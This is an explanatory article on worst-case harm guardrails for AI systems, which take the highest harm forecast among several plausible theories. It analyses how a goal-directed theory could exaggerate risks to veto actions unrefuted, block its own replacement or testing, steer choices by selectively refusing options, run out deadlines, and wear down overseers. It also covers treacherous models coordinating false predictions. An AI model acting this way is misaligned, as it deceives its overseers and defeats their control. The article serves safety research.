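# Exaggerated harm forecasts and veto power in worst-case AI safety rules

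## What is a worst-case harm rule, and why does it give every plausible model a veto?

A worst-case harm rule determines whether an AI system may carry out a proposed action. The system consults several models of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause some specified harm. If the highest of these probabilities is over a fixed limit, the system doesn't take the action. Researchers have proposed such rules, also called pessimistic aggregation, for situations in which nobody can tell which model is right and a mistake could be catastrophic.

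Suppose a hospital has an AI agent look after its computers, and the agent proposes to install an urgent security update on the patient-records server. The hospital wants to avoid an outage that interrupts treatment, and has set the limit at a 5% chance. Six models, A to F, assess the plan. Five of them estimate the chance of an outage at 1% or 2%, but model D estimates it at 20%. Because that one estimate is over the limit, the system drops the update, and the server stays open to attack. Model D may capture a fault in the server that the other five leave out, in which case the rule has prevented an outage. But if model D is wrong, the hospital has lost a useful repair even though the other five models were accurate.

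Each of the six models is a *member*, and the probability it gives is its *harm forecast*. Model D has a *veto* because its forecast alone is enough to block the action. If the true risk was below the limit, that forecast was a *false alarm*, whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

### Theories, weights and thresholds

The most developed version of the rule comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* It is Bayesian, meaning that it revises the probability of each member as data arrive. The members are *theories*, which are probability models of the world that assign a probability to every sequence of observations the system might make. One theory, the true one, generates the observations, but nobody knows which it is.

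Every theory starts with a *prior*, its weight before any data come in. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true theory is among the theories considered and has a prior above zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out a wider plan for building AI without goals of its own, uses a prior that favours short theories by halving a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description. A theory's *posterior weight* is its prior multiplied by the probability it assigned to the observed data, rescaled so that all the posterior weights sum to 1. This is the probability that the theory is true, given the data so far.

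Suppose there are just two theories of the hospital's server, with equal priors. On the first, an update of this sort causes an outage one time in a hundred, and on the second, one time in five. Ten updates then go through without an outage. The probability of that record is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, under the first theory and 0.8^10, or about 0.11, under the second. The second theory's weight therefore falls from 50% to about 11%, which is a big drop but doesn't rule the theory out.

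This framework treats harm as a yes-or-no event, and each theory supplies a probability that the action causes the specified harm, given the situation, the action and the data. The severity of the harm affects the calculation only through the designers' choice of what to count as harm. The designers don't have to define harm completely, because Bengio and colleagues allow theories to differ over what "harm" means as well as over the facts. A high forecast can therefore come from a different interpretation of the safety specification.

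The *threshold* is the harm probability above which the system blocks the action (5% in the hospital), and the *fallback* is what happens when the action is blocked. The simplest fallback is to do nothing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also mentions handing the job to a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds, or passing the question to a person. In other designs, the judgment of a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy, replaces the system's own forecast. The choice of fallback matters because doing nothing isn't always safe, as when a server is left unpatched. The 2024 rule uses only the forecast harm of the action, whereas Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare it with the forecast harm of abstaining.

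### Why the highest forecast and not the average

Bengio and colleagues explain their choice by imagining a committee of wise people who hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member has the correct theory, but no one knows who. Averaging the members' harm forecasts amounts to a vote in which everyone has equal say, which goes well if the majority happens to agree with the member who is right.

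Averaging a committee's forecasts may not block a dangerous action if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Suppose nine of ten members forecast a 0.5% chance of harm and the tenth forecasts 40%. The average is 4.45%, just under a 5% threshold, so the action goes ahead. If the tenth member has the correct theory, the committee has approved an action with a 40% chance of harm.

The highest forecast can't understate the risk, because someone on the committee is right and the highest forecast is at least as high as theirs. A method that returns any lower number can't guarantee this, since it will understate the risk if the most pessimistic member is right.

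Averaging can still be reasonable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends it over the common practice of training a network that settles on a single explanation, since that may arbitrarily be the explanation on which an action looks harmless. Over many committees like the one above, with each member equally likely to be right, 4.45% would be the correct overall rate of harm. But there is only one actual world, and an average over worlds that seemed possible gives little assurance to someone who wants a guarantee about the actual one.

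### Which theories count

Members of a real committee aren't equally wise, and theories differ even more in plausibility. The mathematics allows infinitely many theories, and one of them may well predict that making a cup of tea will end in disaster. A rule that took the highest forecast over all of them could block every action, so the rule needs a cut-off based on posterior weight.

Bengio and colleagues list the theories from the most to the least probable and pick a number α between 0 and 1. A theory belongs to the *credible set* if its posterior weight is at least α times the summed weight of itself and all the theories above it in the list. Only theories in the credible set count towards the highest forecast. With α at 0.1 and some invented weights, the hospital's six models come out like this:

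| Model | Posterior weight | Running total | One tenth of the total | In the credible set? | Harm forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 3% | yes | 1% |
| B | 25% | 55% | 5.5% | yes | 1% |
| C | 20% | 75% | 7.5% | yes | 2% |
| D | 12% | 87% | 8.7% | yes | 20% |
| E | 8% | 95% | 9.5% | no | 1% |
| F | 5% | 100% | 10% | no | 1% |

The weighted average of the six forecasts is about 3.5%, which would allow the update, but the highest forecast in the credible set is 20%, which blocks it. If model D's forecast rose to 33%, the average would also exceed 5% and block the update. But a model can never move the average by more than its own weight, whereas under the worst-case rule, weight stops mattering once a model is in the set. Model D, with a weight of 12%, can block the update just as model A could with a weight of 30%. If the 20% forecast had come from model E instead, it wouldn't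 have counted, because E is outside the set.

The credible set is always finite, even when the list of theories is infinite. Each theory added after the first must make up at least a fraction α of the running total that includes it, so it multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − α). The total starts at the leading theory's weight and can't exceed 1. If α is 0.1 and the leading weight is 0.3, a set of N theories must satisfy 0.3 × (1/0.9)^(N−1) ≤ 1, so N is at most 12. The limit is tighter still because the theories are listed from heaviest to lightest. The last theory in the set can make up at most 1/N of the total, but it must make up at least α, so N can't exceed 1/α, which is 10 in this example whatever the leading weight.

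*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier agent that selects its models differently. It takes the most probable world-models until their combined weight reaches a chosen level, β, and then values each plan by the lowest reward that any of them predicts. With β at 90%, model E would be included too. A higher β makes the agent safer but also lets more models veto a plan. In a 2020 post of the same title, Cohen admitted that it wasn't clear to him how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism where people could be confident of its safety.

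### What the rule guarantees

The central result is Proposition 4.5 of the 2024 paper. Pick a failure probability δ that you can live with. If α is smaller than δ times the prior on the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at all times, in every situation and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest harm forecast in the credible set

The proof assumes realizability and follows the true theory's posterior weight over time. Bengio and colleagues show that the reciprocal of this weight does not rise on average as data come in. Such a quantity has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever multiplying his stake by twenty. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller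 than this product, the true theory then stays in the credible set, because no running total exceeds 1, and the highest forecast in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

The condition on α is strict. With a prior of 0.2 on the true theory and δ at 5%, α has to be below 0.01, so the set can hold a hundred theories, each with a veto. With the α of 0.1 in the hospital example, the guarantee would hold with a probability of less than 80% even if the true theory started with half of all the weight. And under a prior that halves with every bit, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down starts with a weight of around one in 10^30. Designers could loosen the condition by treating the weights after a large body of early data as the prior for deployment, but a stronger guarantee would still require a smaller α, which allows more theories a veto.

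The guarantee is also one-sided, because it limits how far the system can underestimate harm but not how far it can overestimate it. A useless system that forecast certain harm from every action would still satisfy the inequality.

Wrong theories sometimes lose their vetoes as data accumulates. In the two-theory example, an eleventh uneventful update takes the pessimistic theory's weight below 9%, and with α at 0.1 it drops out of the set. More generally, if the observations are independent draws from one fixed source and every theory predicts them differently, the true theory's weight tends to 1 and eventually it is the only one left. But an agent's actions change what it sees next, so its observations aren't independent draws. Proposition 4.5 holds without that assumption, but it guarantees only that the true theory stays in the set, not that the others drop out.

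Sometimes the rule depends on keeping rival theories in the credible set. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that agree about every observation so far. In one, "harm" means that harm has occurred, and in the other, it means that the monitoring equipment has recorded harm. While the equipment works, no observation can distinguish the two, and with a small enough α both very probably stay in the credible set. Suppose the agent then considers disabling the equipment. The second theory predicts no harm, because none will be recorded. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, its forecast alone stops the action, however many theories of the other kind there are, whereas a vote among the theories might well have allowed it.

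A theory that fits all the data but wrongly forecasts disaster from a harmless action has the same protection. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems, noting that some simple theories may fit a dataset of any size and still predict harm from safe actions. Their small simulation also produced guardrails that blocked nearly everything. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio asks whether one can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it, and leaves the question open.

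### Members with goals of their own

Unlike a theory that is simply mistaken, a *goal-directed member* of the set chooses its forecasts for their effect on what happens, not for their accuracy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* counts a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this test because it prefers winning, but a classifier that has only learned to give accurate probabilities does not. While the true theory is in the set, a dishonest member can't pull the maximum below that theory's forecast by forecasting too little harm, but the worst-case rule has no protection against a forecast that is too high. A theory could be goal-directed because it is in effect a program that produces predictions, and the program may contain something that plans. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020)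 argues that very short programs can describe whole worlds, that some of these worlds would contain beings with preferences, and that such beings would have a motive to alter any predictions drawn from their world. (The Solomonoff prior is a prior over all computer programs that favours the short ones.) The theory would gain weight by predicting accurately until a false prediction served those beings' goals. In the discussion under Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Paul Christiano, who first made the argument Xu presents, sketched a case in which one bad hypothesis forecasts catastrophe from the correct action while nearly all the others forecast correctly.

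The other route is through training. Nobody can write out every theory and calculate the results exactly, so a working system would use neural networks to approximate them, or might use several trained networks as its members. A network that learns to imitate people may pick up their aims along with their knowledge. If training then rewards it for answers that human raters like, it learns to affect people. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Such a network wouldn't need a body or an internet connection to achieve its goals, because people and other machines act on its forecasts.

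For Bayesian guardrails, all of this is a theoretical and disputed possibility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that hidden goals make a theory longer, and that ten extra bits cut its prior by a factor of 1,024. It adds that planning would use up computation the network needs for accurate prediction, but grants that the threat needs more research. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) consider six similar arguments about networks that learn to imitate people, and reject them all. They answer the argument about beings in short programs by pointing out that there is always a simpler hypothesis, which keeps the range of worlds the beings would have chosen from but leaves out the beings. Cole Wyeth, however, reports in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that he has partly come round to the argument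 about the beings. He had long thought it mistaken because a sound way of weighing hypotheses shouldn't be open to attack.

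## How does one exaggerated forecast block an action without being refuted?

Suppose the hospital's agent proposes another update, for a server on which the hospital accepts at most a 1% chance of an outage. There are five theories, with posterior weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and α is 0.04. Theory 5, which has the lowest weight, needs at least 0.04 to enter the credible set, so all five are included. Theories 1 to 4 correctly give a 0.1% chance of an outage. Theory 5 is a goal-directed member that exaggerates the danger of this one update but matches the other theories' predictions about everything else.

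### How far theory 5 has to exaggerate

Under the worst-case rule, a forecast of 1.1% is enough, even though 95% of the weight is on theories that forecast 0.1%.

Proposition 3.3 of the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues leads to a different rule that uses the weights. The system multiplies each theory's weight by its harm forecast, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's forecast to decide whether to block an action. For theory 1, the product is 0.40 × 0.1%, or 0.04%. For theory 5, with a forecast of 1.1%, it is 0.05 × 1.1%, or 0.055%. So the system picks theory 5 and blocks the update, because it uses the full 1.1% forecast without reducing it to reflect the theory's low weight.

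The proposition applies when the observations are independent and no two theories predict them identically, so the true theory eventually has the most weight. After that, another theory can have a larger product than the true one only if it forecasts more harm, so the forecast the system uses can't be too low. The proposition doesn't give the amount of data this takes, and like Proposition 4.5, it puts no limit on forecasts that are too high.

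A weighted average is much harder to push over the 1% limit. Theories 1 to 4 contribute 0.95 × 0.1%, or 0.095%, so theory 5 has to contribute the other 0.905 percentage points. Since its weight is 0.05, that takes a forecast of about 18%. A weighted median sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order, and returns the forecast at which the total reaches half. Here it returns 0.1%, whatever theory 5's forecast is.

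The table also gives the weight below which theory 5 couldn't block the update even with a forecast of 100%, if the other four kept the same weights relative to each other.

| Rule | Forecast that theory 5 needs in order to block | Weight below which it can never block |
|---|---|---|
| Highest forecast in the credible set | just over 1% | 4% |
| Largest weight times harm (Proposition 3.3) | just over 1% | about 0.04% |
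| Weighted average | about 18% | about 0.9% |
| Weighted median | none is high enough | 50% |

The Proposition 3.3 rule is the most vulnerable to theories with very little weight. It has no credible set, so a theory with a weight of only 0.1% could still block the update by forecasting a 43% chance of an outage. The worst-case rule would exclude that theory, and under the average it would have too little weight to matter. Theory 5 has no effect on the median, but that would still be the case if theory 5 alone were right.

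### Why the exaggeration can be free

A theory normally loses some weight when its forecast is false. If the system installed the update and nothing went wrong, theory 5 would lose about 1% of its weight relative to theory 1, because that outcome had a probability of 98.9% under theory 5 and 99.9% under theory 1.

But the system has blocked the update, so it never finds out whether an outage would have followed. It observes an ordinary day on which nobody installed anything, and all five theories gave the same probabilities to that day's events. Theory 5 therefore still has an eighth of theory 1's weight at the end of the day. The ratio will be the same in ten years if the system keeps blocking the update and the two theories differ only over what would happen if it were installed.

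Underestimates of risk don't persist in this way. If theory 5 had put the risk too low and the system had acted on that estimate, the update would have gone ahead, and outages would eventually have provided evidence against the theory.

Bengio and colleagues calculate how quickly data reduce a false theory's weight relative to the true one's. If the observations are independent, the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's weight to the false one's grows at each step, on average, by the relative entropy between the two theories. Relative entropy measures how differently they predict the observations, so it is zero if they disagree only about blocked actions. Proposition 3.3 excludes such pairs because it requires all the theories to differ in their predictions of the observations. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover the five theories here, although a designer could still apply the rule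 to them. Proposition 4.5 drops this requirement, so it allows theory 5.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that the effect can be permanent. Two theories disagree only about the first observation. If that observation happens to be misleading, the true theory loses weight that no amount of later data can restore.

Sometimes a theory can exaggerate harm without being refuted even when the system takes the action. The framework lets designers treat harm either as something the system observes, such as an outage in the server's log, or as something each theory infers from what the system observes, such as whether a delay made a patient worse. In the second case, the observations never establish whether harm occurred, so a theory that overstates it can keep its weight through any number of harmless actions.

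The same arithmetic protects the theory that warns against tampering with the monitoring equipment. Its rival equates harm with recorded harm. While the equipment works, the ratio between the two theories' weights stays exactly as the priors set it. If the equipment ever failed, the records would fit the rival better, and the ratio would shift in the rival's favour, perhaps by a lot. A designer who looked only at the weights couldn't tell this valuable warning from theory 5's false one.

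The closest precedent comes from work on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice of prior can make this agent follow any computable policy, however poor. Their prior includes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it departs. This environment predicts what happens under the policy as well as the others do, so its weight stays constant while the agent obeys. They call this a dogmatic prior because the agent keeps to the policy to avoid a punishment it never tests. The agent departs only if the policy's expected reward is so low that it would lose little by doing so. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*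 (2016) generalises the construction by giving every environment a twin that is identical under the policy and punishes any departure.

AIXI averages over environments, so the punishing one needs a lot of weight. In Leike and Hutter's proof, its share of the weight is 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the expected reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) above which the agent is sure to stay with the policy. With ε at 0.01, that's about 99%. Under a worst-case rule, a punishing twin only has to be in the credible set, and theory 5 is in it with a weight of 5%.

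The dogmatic prior remains a standard example of how AIXI can fail to learn, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions the usual remedy of making the agent explore. An agent that tries the forbidden action learns that it doesn't lead to hell. But a harm guardrail is meant to prevent such experiments, and Bengio and colleagues offer their bounds as guarantees that don't depend on potentially harmful exploration.

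### Apples, bail and bank loans

Statisticians and computer scientists have long studied learners that see the results of only one of their two choices. In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) analysed a learner that inspects each apple in a series and must taste or discard it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner's record of a discarded apple has a star instead of an answer.

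Getting no feedback on rejected options matters most to a learner that has reason to reject by default. Imagine infinitely many kinds of apple, of which exactly one is good. A learner that hears the truth about every apple makes at most one mistake before it knows the good kind. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the learner hears only about the apples it tastes, even the best learner can expect a number of mistakes that grows with the square root of the number of apples it is offered. If exactly one kind is rotten instead, the learner can taste everything and make at most one mistake, so the one-sided feedback does no harm. A guardrail that treats most unfamiliar actions as dangerous is in the same position as the learner with only one good kind to find.

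When people make the decisions, the same difficulty is called *selective labels*. A judge finds out whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge grants bail, and *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that this makes it hard to test whether an algorithm would decide better. The cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample, because earlier judges picked them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, similarly describes the core of the problem as evaluation data that come from the decision system people want to improve.

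In lending, *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) describes false rejections as self-reinforcing, because the bank never learns that a rejected applicant would have repaid. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a learner can get stuck through bad luck, without anyone lying. In their example, one case in ten belongs to a kind that has nothing in common with the others and has a true value slightly above the cut-off for acceptance. Noise in the early data has a fixed chance of putting the estimate for that kind below the cut-off. If the learner updates only on the cases it accepts, it may then never see the outcome of another case of that kind, and its expected losses grow in proportion to time.

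Retraining can even strengthen the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an example that can be put in terms of loans. Nine in ten applicants are of one type, the rest are of another, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter, which lowers the common type's score as it raises the rare type's. If the parameter initially favours the rare type at all, the lender accepts only that type, and every loan is repaid. Retraining on those loans pushes the parameter to its most extreme value, so the lender rejects the common type with more confidence than before. A model retrained on the whole population would have accepted everyone.

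*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production system that screens AI agents' actions, warns that the share of actions a guardrail blocks is not an estimate of its false positives. Such an estimate requires cases whose right answer is known or that someone has judged independently. If the hospital's system blocks one update in fifty, the hospital can't tell from that figure alone whether any of the blocks were justified. A lender can check whether its rejections were justified by approving every application for a while, as the platform in *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) did for three weeks, but such a trial is harder to justify when the feared result is a catastrophe rather than a bad loan.

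### What an exaggeration can cost

Theory 5 has to predict ordinary events well, or it falls out of the credible set and loses its veto. Its weight can fall only from 0.05 to 0.04 before that happens. If it gave each ordinary event 1% less probability than the other theories do, for example 49.5% where they give 50%, it would drop out after 24 observations. A member with a goal of its own therefore can't get a veto by raising alarms at random, because it has to forecast everything people can check about as well as its rivals do.

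Theory 5 also loses weight if its exaggerated forecast implies something observable that doesn't happen. Suppose it forecasts an outage because its model of the server has a failing disk. A failing disk should cause errors in the server's log even while the update is on hold. If theory 5 puts the chance of such an error at 10% a day and the other theories put it at 1%, three days without an error are enough to remove theory 5 from the set. A fault that only this update can trigger would be harder to refute, because it leaves no trace until someone installs the update. The fault would also have to leave the similar updates that the system does allow unaffected, since those produce evidence.

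So the safest false theory for a goal-directed member copies a good theory and adds a narrow exception. The exception makes the theory longer, which lowers its weight because the prior halves with every extra bit. A copy of theory 1 that is three bits longer has an eighth of theory 1's weight, or 0.05, the same as theory 5. A fourth bit would reduce that to 0.025 and put the copy outside the set. Three bits aren't enough to describe an update, let alone a fault, so this particular credible set would probably exclude any exaggeration that needs a special clause.

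That protection weakens as α gets smaller, and the guarantee in Proposition 4.5 requires a very small α. With α at one in a million, a copy of theory 1 with an 18-bit exception could still have a veto. A smaller α makes the system less likely to drop the true theory, but it also lets more complicated false theories keep a veto.

Some exaggerations don't need an exception. A theory that counts any change to a running server as harm is short, and it agrees with every observation if nobody records harm separately. It would block the update simply because of how it defines harm. A goal-directed member could use such a definition as cover, but an honest theory could also contain one, because the designers deliberately left the meaning of "harm" open.

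### Small exaggerations and large ones

The worst-case rule responds to a forecast of 1.1% the same way it responds to one of 90%. A goal-directed member that knows the threshold therefore gains nothing by going far above it, and a small exaggeration is much harder to refute. Suppose the hospital overrules the system and repeatedly installs such updates without trouble. Theory 5 would drop out of the credible set at the 24th installation if its forecast was 1.1%, at the second if it was 20%, and at the first if it was 90%.

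An outage at the hospital's first installation, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance, would also favour the small exaggeration. Theory 5 gave that outcome eleven times the probability that the other theories did, so its weight would rise from 5% to about 37%, even though its forecast was less accurate than theirs.

A member that doesn't know the threshold has to give a higher forecast to be sure of blocking the update, and in a system that averages forecasts, it has to go up to about 18%. That is 180 times what every other theory forecasts, so it would probably prompt someone to investigate. But a hazard that only one theory captures would produce the same pattern of forecasts, and the worst-case rule exists to guard against such hazards.

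A forecast of 1.1% is harder still to interpret. Suppose the hospital has installed 998 updates without an outage, 90 of them since it replaced the server. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that haven't happened yet, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of an outage on the next update after n updates without one. That is 0.1% if all 998 updates are relevant evidence, and 1.1% if only the 90 on the new server are. An honest theory could take either view of the evidence, and the more cautious view would produce the same forecast that theory 5 gives for other reasons.

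In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its prior, model class and data, and not on any preference about the consequences. Such a predictor can still be badly wrong if its prior is poor or its data are thin. Whether a forecast is honest depends on how it was produced, so if two members both forecast 1.1% and only one is honest, no one can tell which from the number alone.

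The same difficulty arises with human experts. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, calculate what probability an expert would state if they also stood to gain or lose from the event. Some payment schemes reward experts for stating what they believe, but an expert with such a stake may still do better by stating something else if their satisfaction doesn't rise in proportion to money. The gap between the statement and the belief depends on the stake and on the expert's attitude to money, so an outsider who knows neither can't infer the belief from the statement. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, study this bias in theory and in an experiment where people have a financial stake in what they predict.

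Theory 5 has a stronger motive to exaggerate than these experts, since its forecast also determines whether the update happens. The usual payment schemes for forecasters, called scoring rules, couldn't discourage this, because they pay once the outcome is known, and a blocked update has no outcome. Theory 5's record on other forecasts may not reveal the exaggeration either, because the hospital can check only its forecasts for updates that went ahead. A goal-directed member could be accurate about all of those while exaggerating only the risks of the updates it wants to stop.

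## When would blocking or delay serve a hidden objective?

Theory 5 can stop an update, but it can't make the system do something else. When it blocks a plan, the system turns to the fallback or to another plan, and a goal-directed member gains only if it prefers that result. It might prefer the fallback to the blocked plan. A delay might be enough if waiting will hand the decision to someone else or permanently remove an option. The member might also block some plans and let others through until the system reaches the one that member wants.

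The member also has to consider what an alarm may cost it, because if it drops out of the credible set it loses every later veto. Blocking is worthwhile when

value of what happens instead − value of the action > value of the later vetoes it expects to lose

If the fallback is to do nothing, the right-hand side is close to zero, since an action nobody takes produces no evidence against the forecast. Even a slight preference for the fallback is then enough for blocking to serve the hidden objective. If the fallback is to ask a person who may approve the action, each false alarm puts some of the member's weight at risk, so the member can serve its objective better by vetoing only the actions that affect that objective.

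### Reasons to prefer a delay

The simplest motive is a preference for the status quo, which requires no long-term planning. Suppose theory 5 is a neural network that learned from the records of the hospital's IT staff, who got complaints whenever they changed anything, and that it learned their aim of avoiding complaints. Updates lead to complaints more often than doing nothing does, so the network exaggerates the risk of every update.

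Another motive for blocking is to prevent an inspection or a replacement. Suppose the agent proposes to install a new version of the guardrail that leaves out theory 5. Theory 5 would have a reason to block this under almost any goal, because it can't promote the goal once it is gone. It forecasts a 1.1% chance that the installation will take down the server, so the old version stays. It could block a test of its own forecasts in the same way. This works only if the hospital lets the guardrail judge such actions, so engineers could prevent it by replacing and testing the guardrail by hand.

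A short delay can have a permanent effect. Suppose the server keeps a log of who opened which patient's file and overwrites each entry after 30 days. On day 29, the agent proposes to copy some entries for an investigation, but theory 5 predicts that the copying will overload the server. An engineer overrules the warning on day 31, after the entries are gone. Even if theory 5 then lost its place in the credible set, it would already have achieved its goal. A member whose only goal has a deadline doesn't need its vetoes after that deadline, so the risk of losing them won't deter it.

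A delay can also change who decides. If the engineer who knows the server would approve a plan but goes home at five, and theory 5 predicts that the night contractor would reject it, theory 5 only has to delay the plan by an hour or two.

### Choosing by refusing

Suppose the hospital needs new backup software, and the agent has found five products, P to T. All five are safe, because each has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage and the limit is 1%. The system installs the most useful product that the guardrail allows. Theory 5's hidden objective is to get T installed, the only product that lets other programs delete old backups without a person's approval.

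| Product | Staff hours saved per week | Forecast of theories 1 to 4 | Forecast of theory 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 0.1% | 1.1% | blocked |
| Q | 45 | 0.1% | 1.1% | blocked |
| R | 40 | 0.1% | 1.1% | blocked |
| S | 30 | 0.1% | 1.1% | blocked |
| T | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | installed |

Theory 5 has chosen the fifth product, T, by vetoing the other four, and the hospital saves 40 fewer hours a week than it would have with P. Theory 5's forecast for T was accurate, so someone who checked only the installed product would find nothing wrong. A member has to block only the products that rank above its favourite. Theory 5 would have needed just one false alarm, about P, if its favourite had been Q.

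A member can also steer an agent that has no ready-made list of options. If the agent revises a blocked plan until some version passes, the member can block every version that doesn't serve its objective. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the software around the predictor may veto or rank candidate outputs on safety grounds, so the system routinely selects among candidates. Their safety argument covers a predictor that lets harm through by underestimating it, which they expect to require either many false forecasts that fit together or very large errors. Theory 5 produced the outcome it favored by overestimating harm, with only four small errors.

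A member that can only force a total stop has much less influence than one with a selective veto. Suppose T is worth 10 to theory 5, P is worth 3, and keeping the old software is worth 0. If theory 5 could only cancel the whole purchase, it would do better to accept P. With a selective veto, it gets T. In general, a selective veto over five safe options lets a member pick any of the five or the fallback, while a total stop lets it pick only between the fallback and whatever the system would otherwise do.

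Someone who prefers the fallback may still find it worth paying to block everything. From the middle of the 17th century, a rule called the *liberum veto* let a single deputy in the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to use the veto because they didn't want their neighbour to reform and grow stronger, even though they couldn't write Polish laws this way. Of about 150 parliaments between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no legislation, and the historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the liberum veto.

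Theory 5 can't use selective blocking to get the hospital to install a product that is likely to cause an outage, because the true theory's forecast would block that product. But the guardrail checks only for the harms the hospital has specified. If the hospital didn't list the loss of old backups as a harm, no member gives a forecast for it, and T passes.

Goal-directed members with different favourites also block each other's choices. Suppose another member wants S and would rather have no new software than T. It blocks T while theory 5 blocks the other four, so the hospital gets no new software. This is worse for the hospital than T, but staff are more likely to notice it.

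Michael Cohen described a subtler kind of steering in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, his 2021 post about a program that learns to imitate a person. The program gives each action a deliberately low probability and, with the remaining probability, lets the person choose. Cohen noted that a model with its own goal could shift some probability from one action the person might choose to another they might also choose that would better serve that goal.

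Suppose the person would choose actions A and B equally often, but one leading model puts A at 30% and B at 70%. If the program uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives each action, it does A 30% of the time, does B 50% of the time, and asks the person the remaining 20% of the time. The person still chooses A and B equally often when asked, so A happens 40% of the time instead of 50%. No single choice looks odd, because the person might have made any of them. However, each answer reduces that model's weight relative to the true model's by about 8% on average.

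### Wearing down the overseers

Each false alarm sent to a person takes some of their time and patience. After enough false alarms, the hospital may relax the rule, either by raising the 1% limit or by raising α so that fewer theories count. Suppose it raises α from 0.04 to 0.12. This removes theory 5, with a weight of 0.05, from the credible set, but it also removes theory 4, with a weight of 0.10. If theory 4 is true, the hospital has stopped the false alarms but lost its guarantee.

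In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen and others argued about whether treacherous models would try to cause blocking or delay. A treacherous model predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve its goal. Cohen's program asks a person when its leading models disagree, so a false prediction leads to a question whose answer exposes the model that made it. Cohen therefore assumed that each treacherous model would try only once.

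If a thousand models all make their false predictions at the same moment, the overseers have to answer one question rather than the thousand they would face if the models spread them out. Spreading them out would therefore exhaust the overseers, and Cohen called it a public good among treacherous models. A model that has used its one attempt gains nothing if the overseers later give up, because only models that are still waiting benefit. He concluded that no model has a reason to choose a worse moment for itself just to make the overseers' work harder. Each would choose a moment when a false prediction would have a large effect, and since some moments matter far more than others, many models might choose the same ones.

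Paul Christiano doubted that this competition would protect anyone. He thought the models would spread out from self-interest, because the system is almost certain to ask at a moment that attracts many of them, and each would have a better chance at a quieter one. Cohen had compared the models to firms that compete until prices fall to cost, even though this wipes out everyone's profit. Christiano answered that such firms have no other way to profit from their machines, whereas a treacherous model can wait for another moment. He thought the models were more like firms that have more countries to sell in than there are firms, so a firm that finds one market crowded does better to sell elsewhere.

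He also tried to set a lower bound on the damage. Suppose the overseers will answer at most a billion questions and there are a billion competent treacherous models. Then the overseers should expect to lose at least as much as they would from the billionth-best opportunity for treachery. If they lost less, one of the better opportunities must have gone unguarded, and a competent model would have taken it.

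Cohen replied that the overseers don't have to guess when to be on guard, because the models make their predictions first and the system asks a question only if they disagree. As long as α is low enough to keep an honest model in the set, a false prediction triggers a question whenever it comes. A treacherous model can then do little except wait for others to make false predictions first, and for the operators to "quietly increase alpha" after the billionth question. Cohen couldn't see which models would go first. He allowed that some might try early in case α was already high enough for them to succeed. But every observation the models receive comes from a question, so they would soon learn that α was too low.

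The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thought that models this capable could probably solve such a coordination problem. Cohen replied that the models act only once and have no causal effect on one another, and that a model that breaks the agreement benefits from the others' restraint as much as those that keep it. He compared them to people waiting for fruit on public trees to ripen, who lose it to anyone willing to eat it slightly early.

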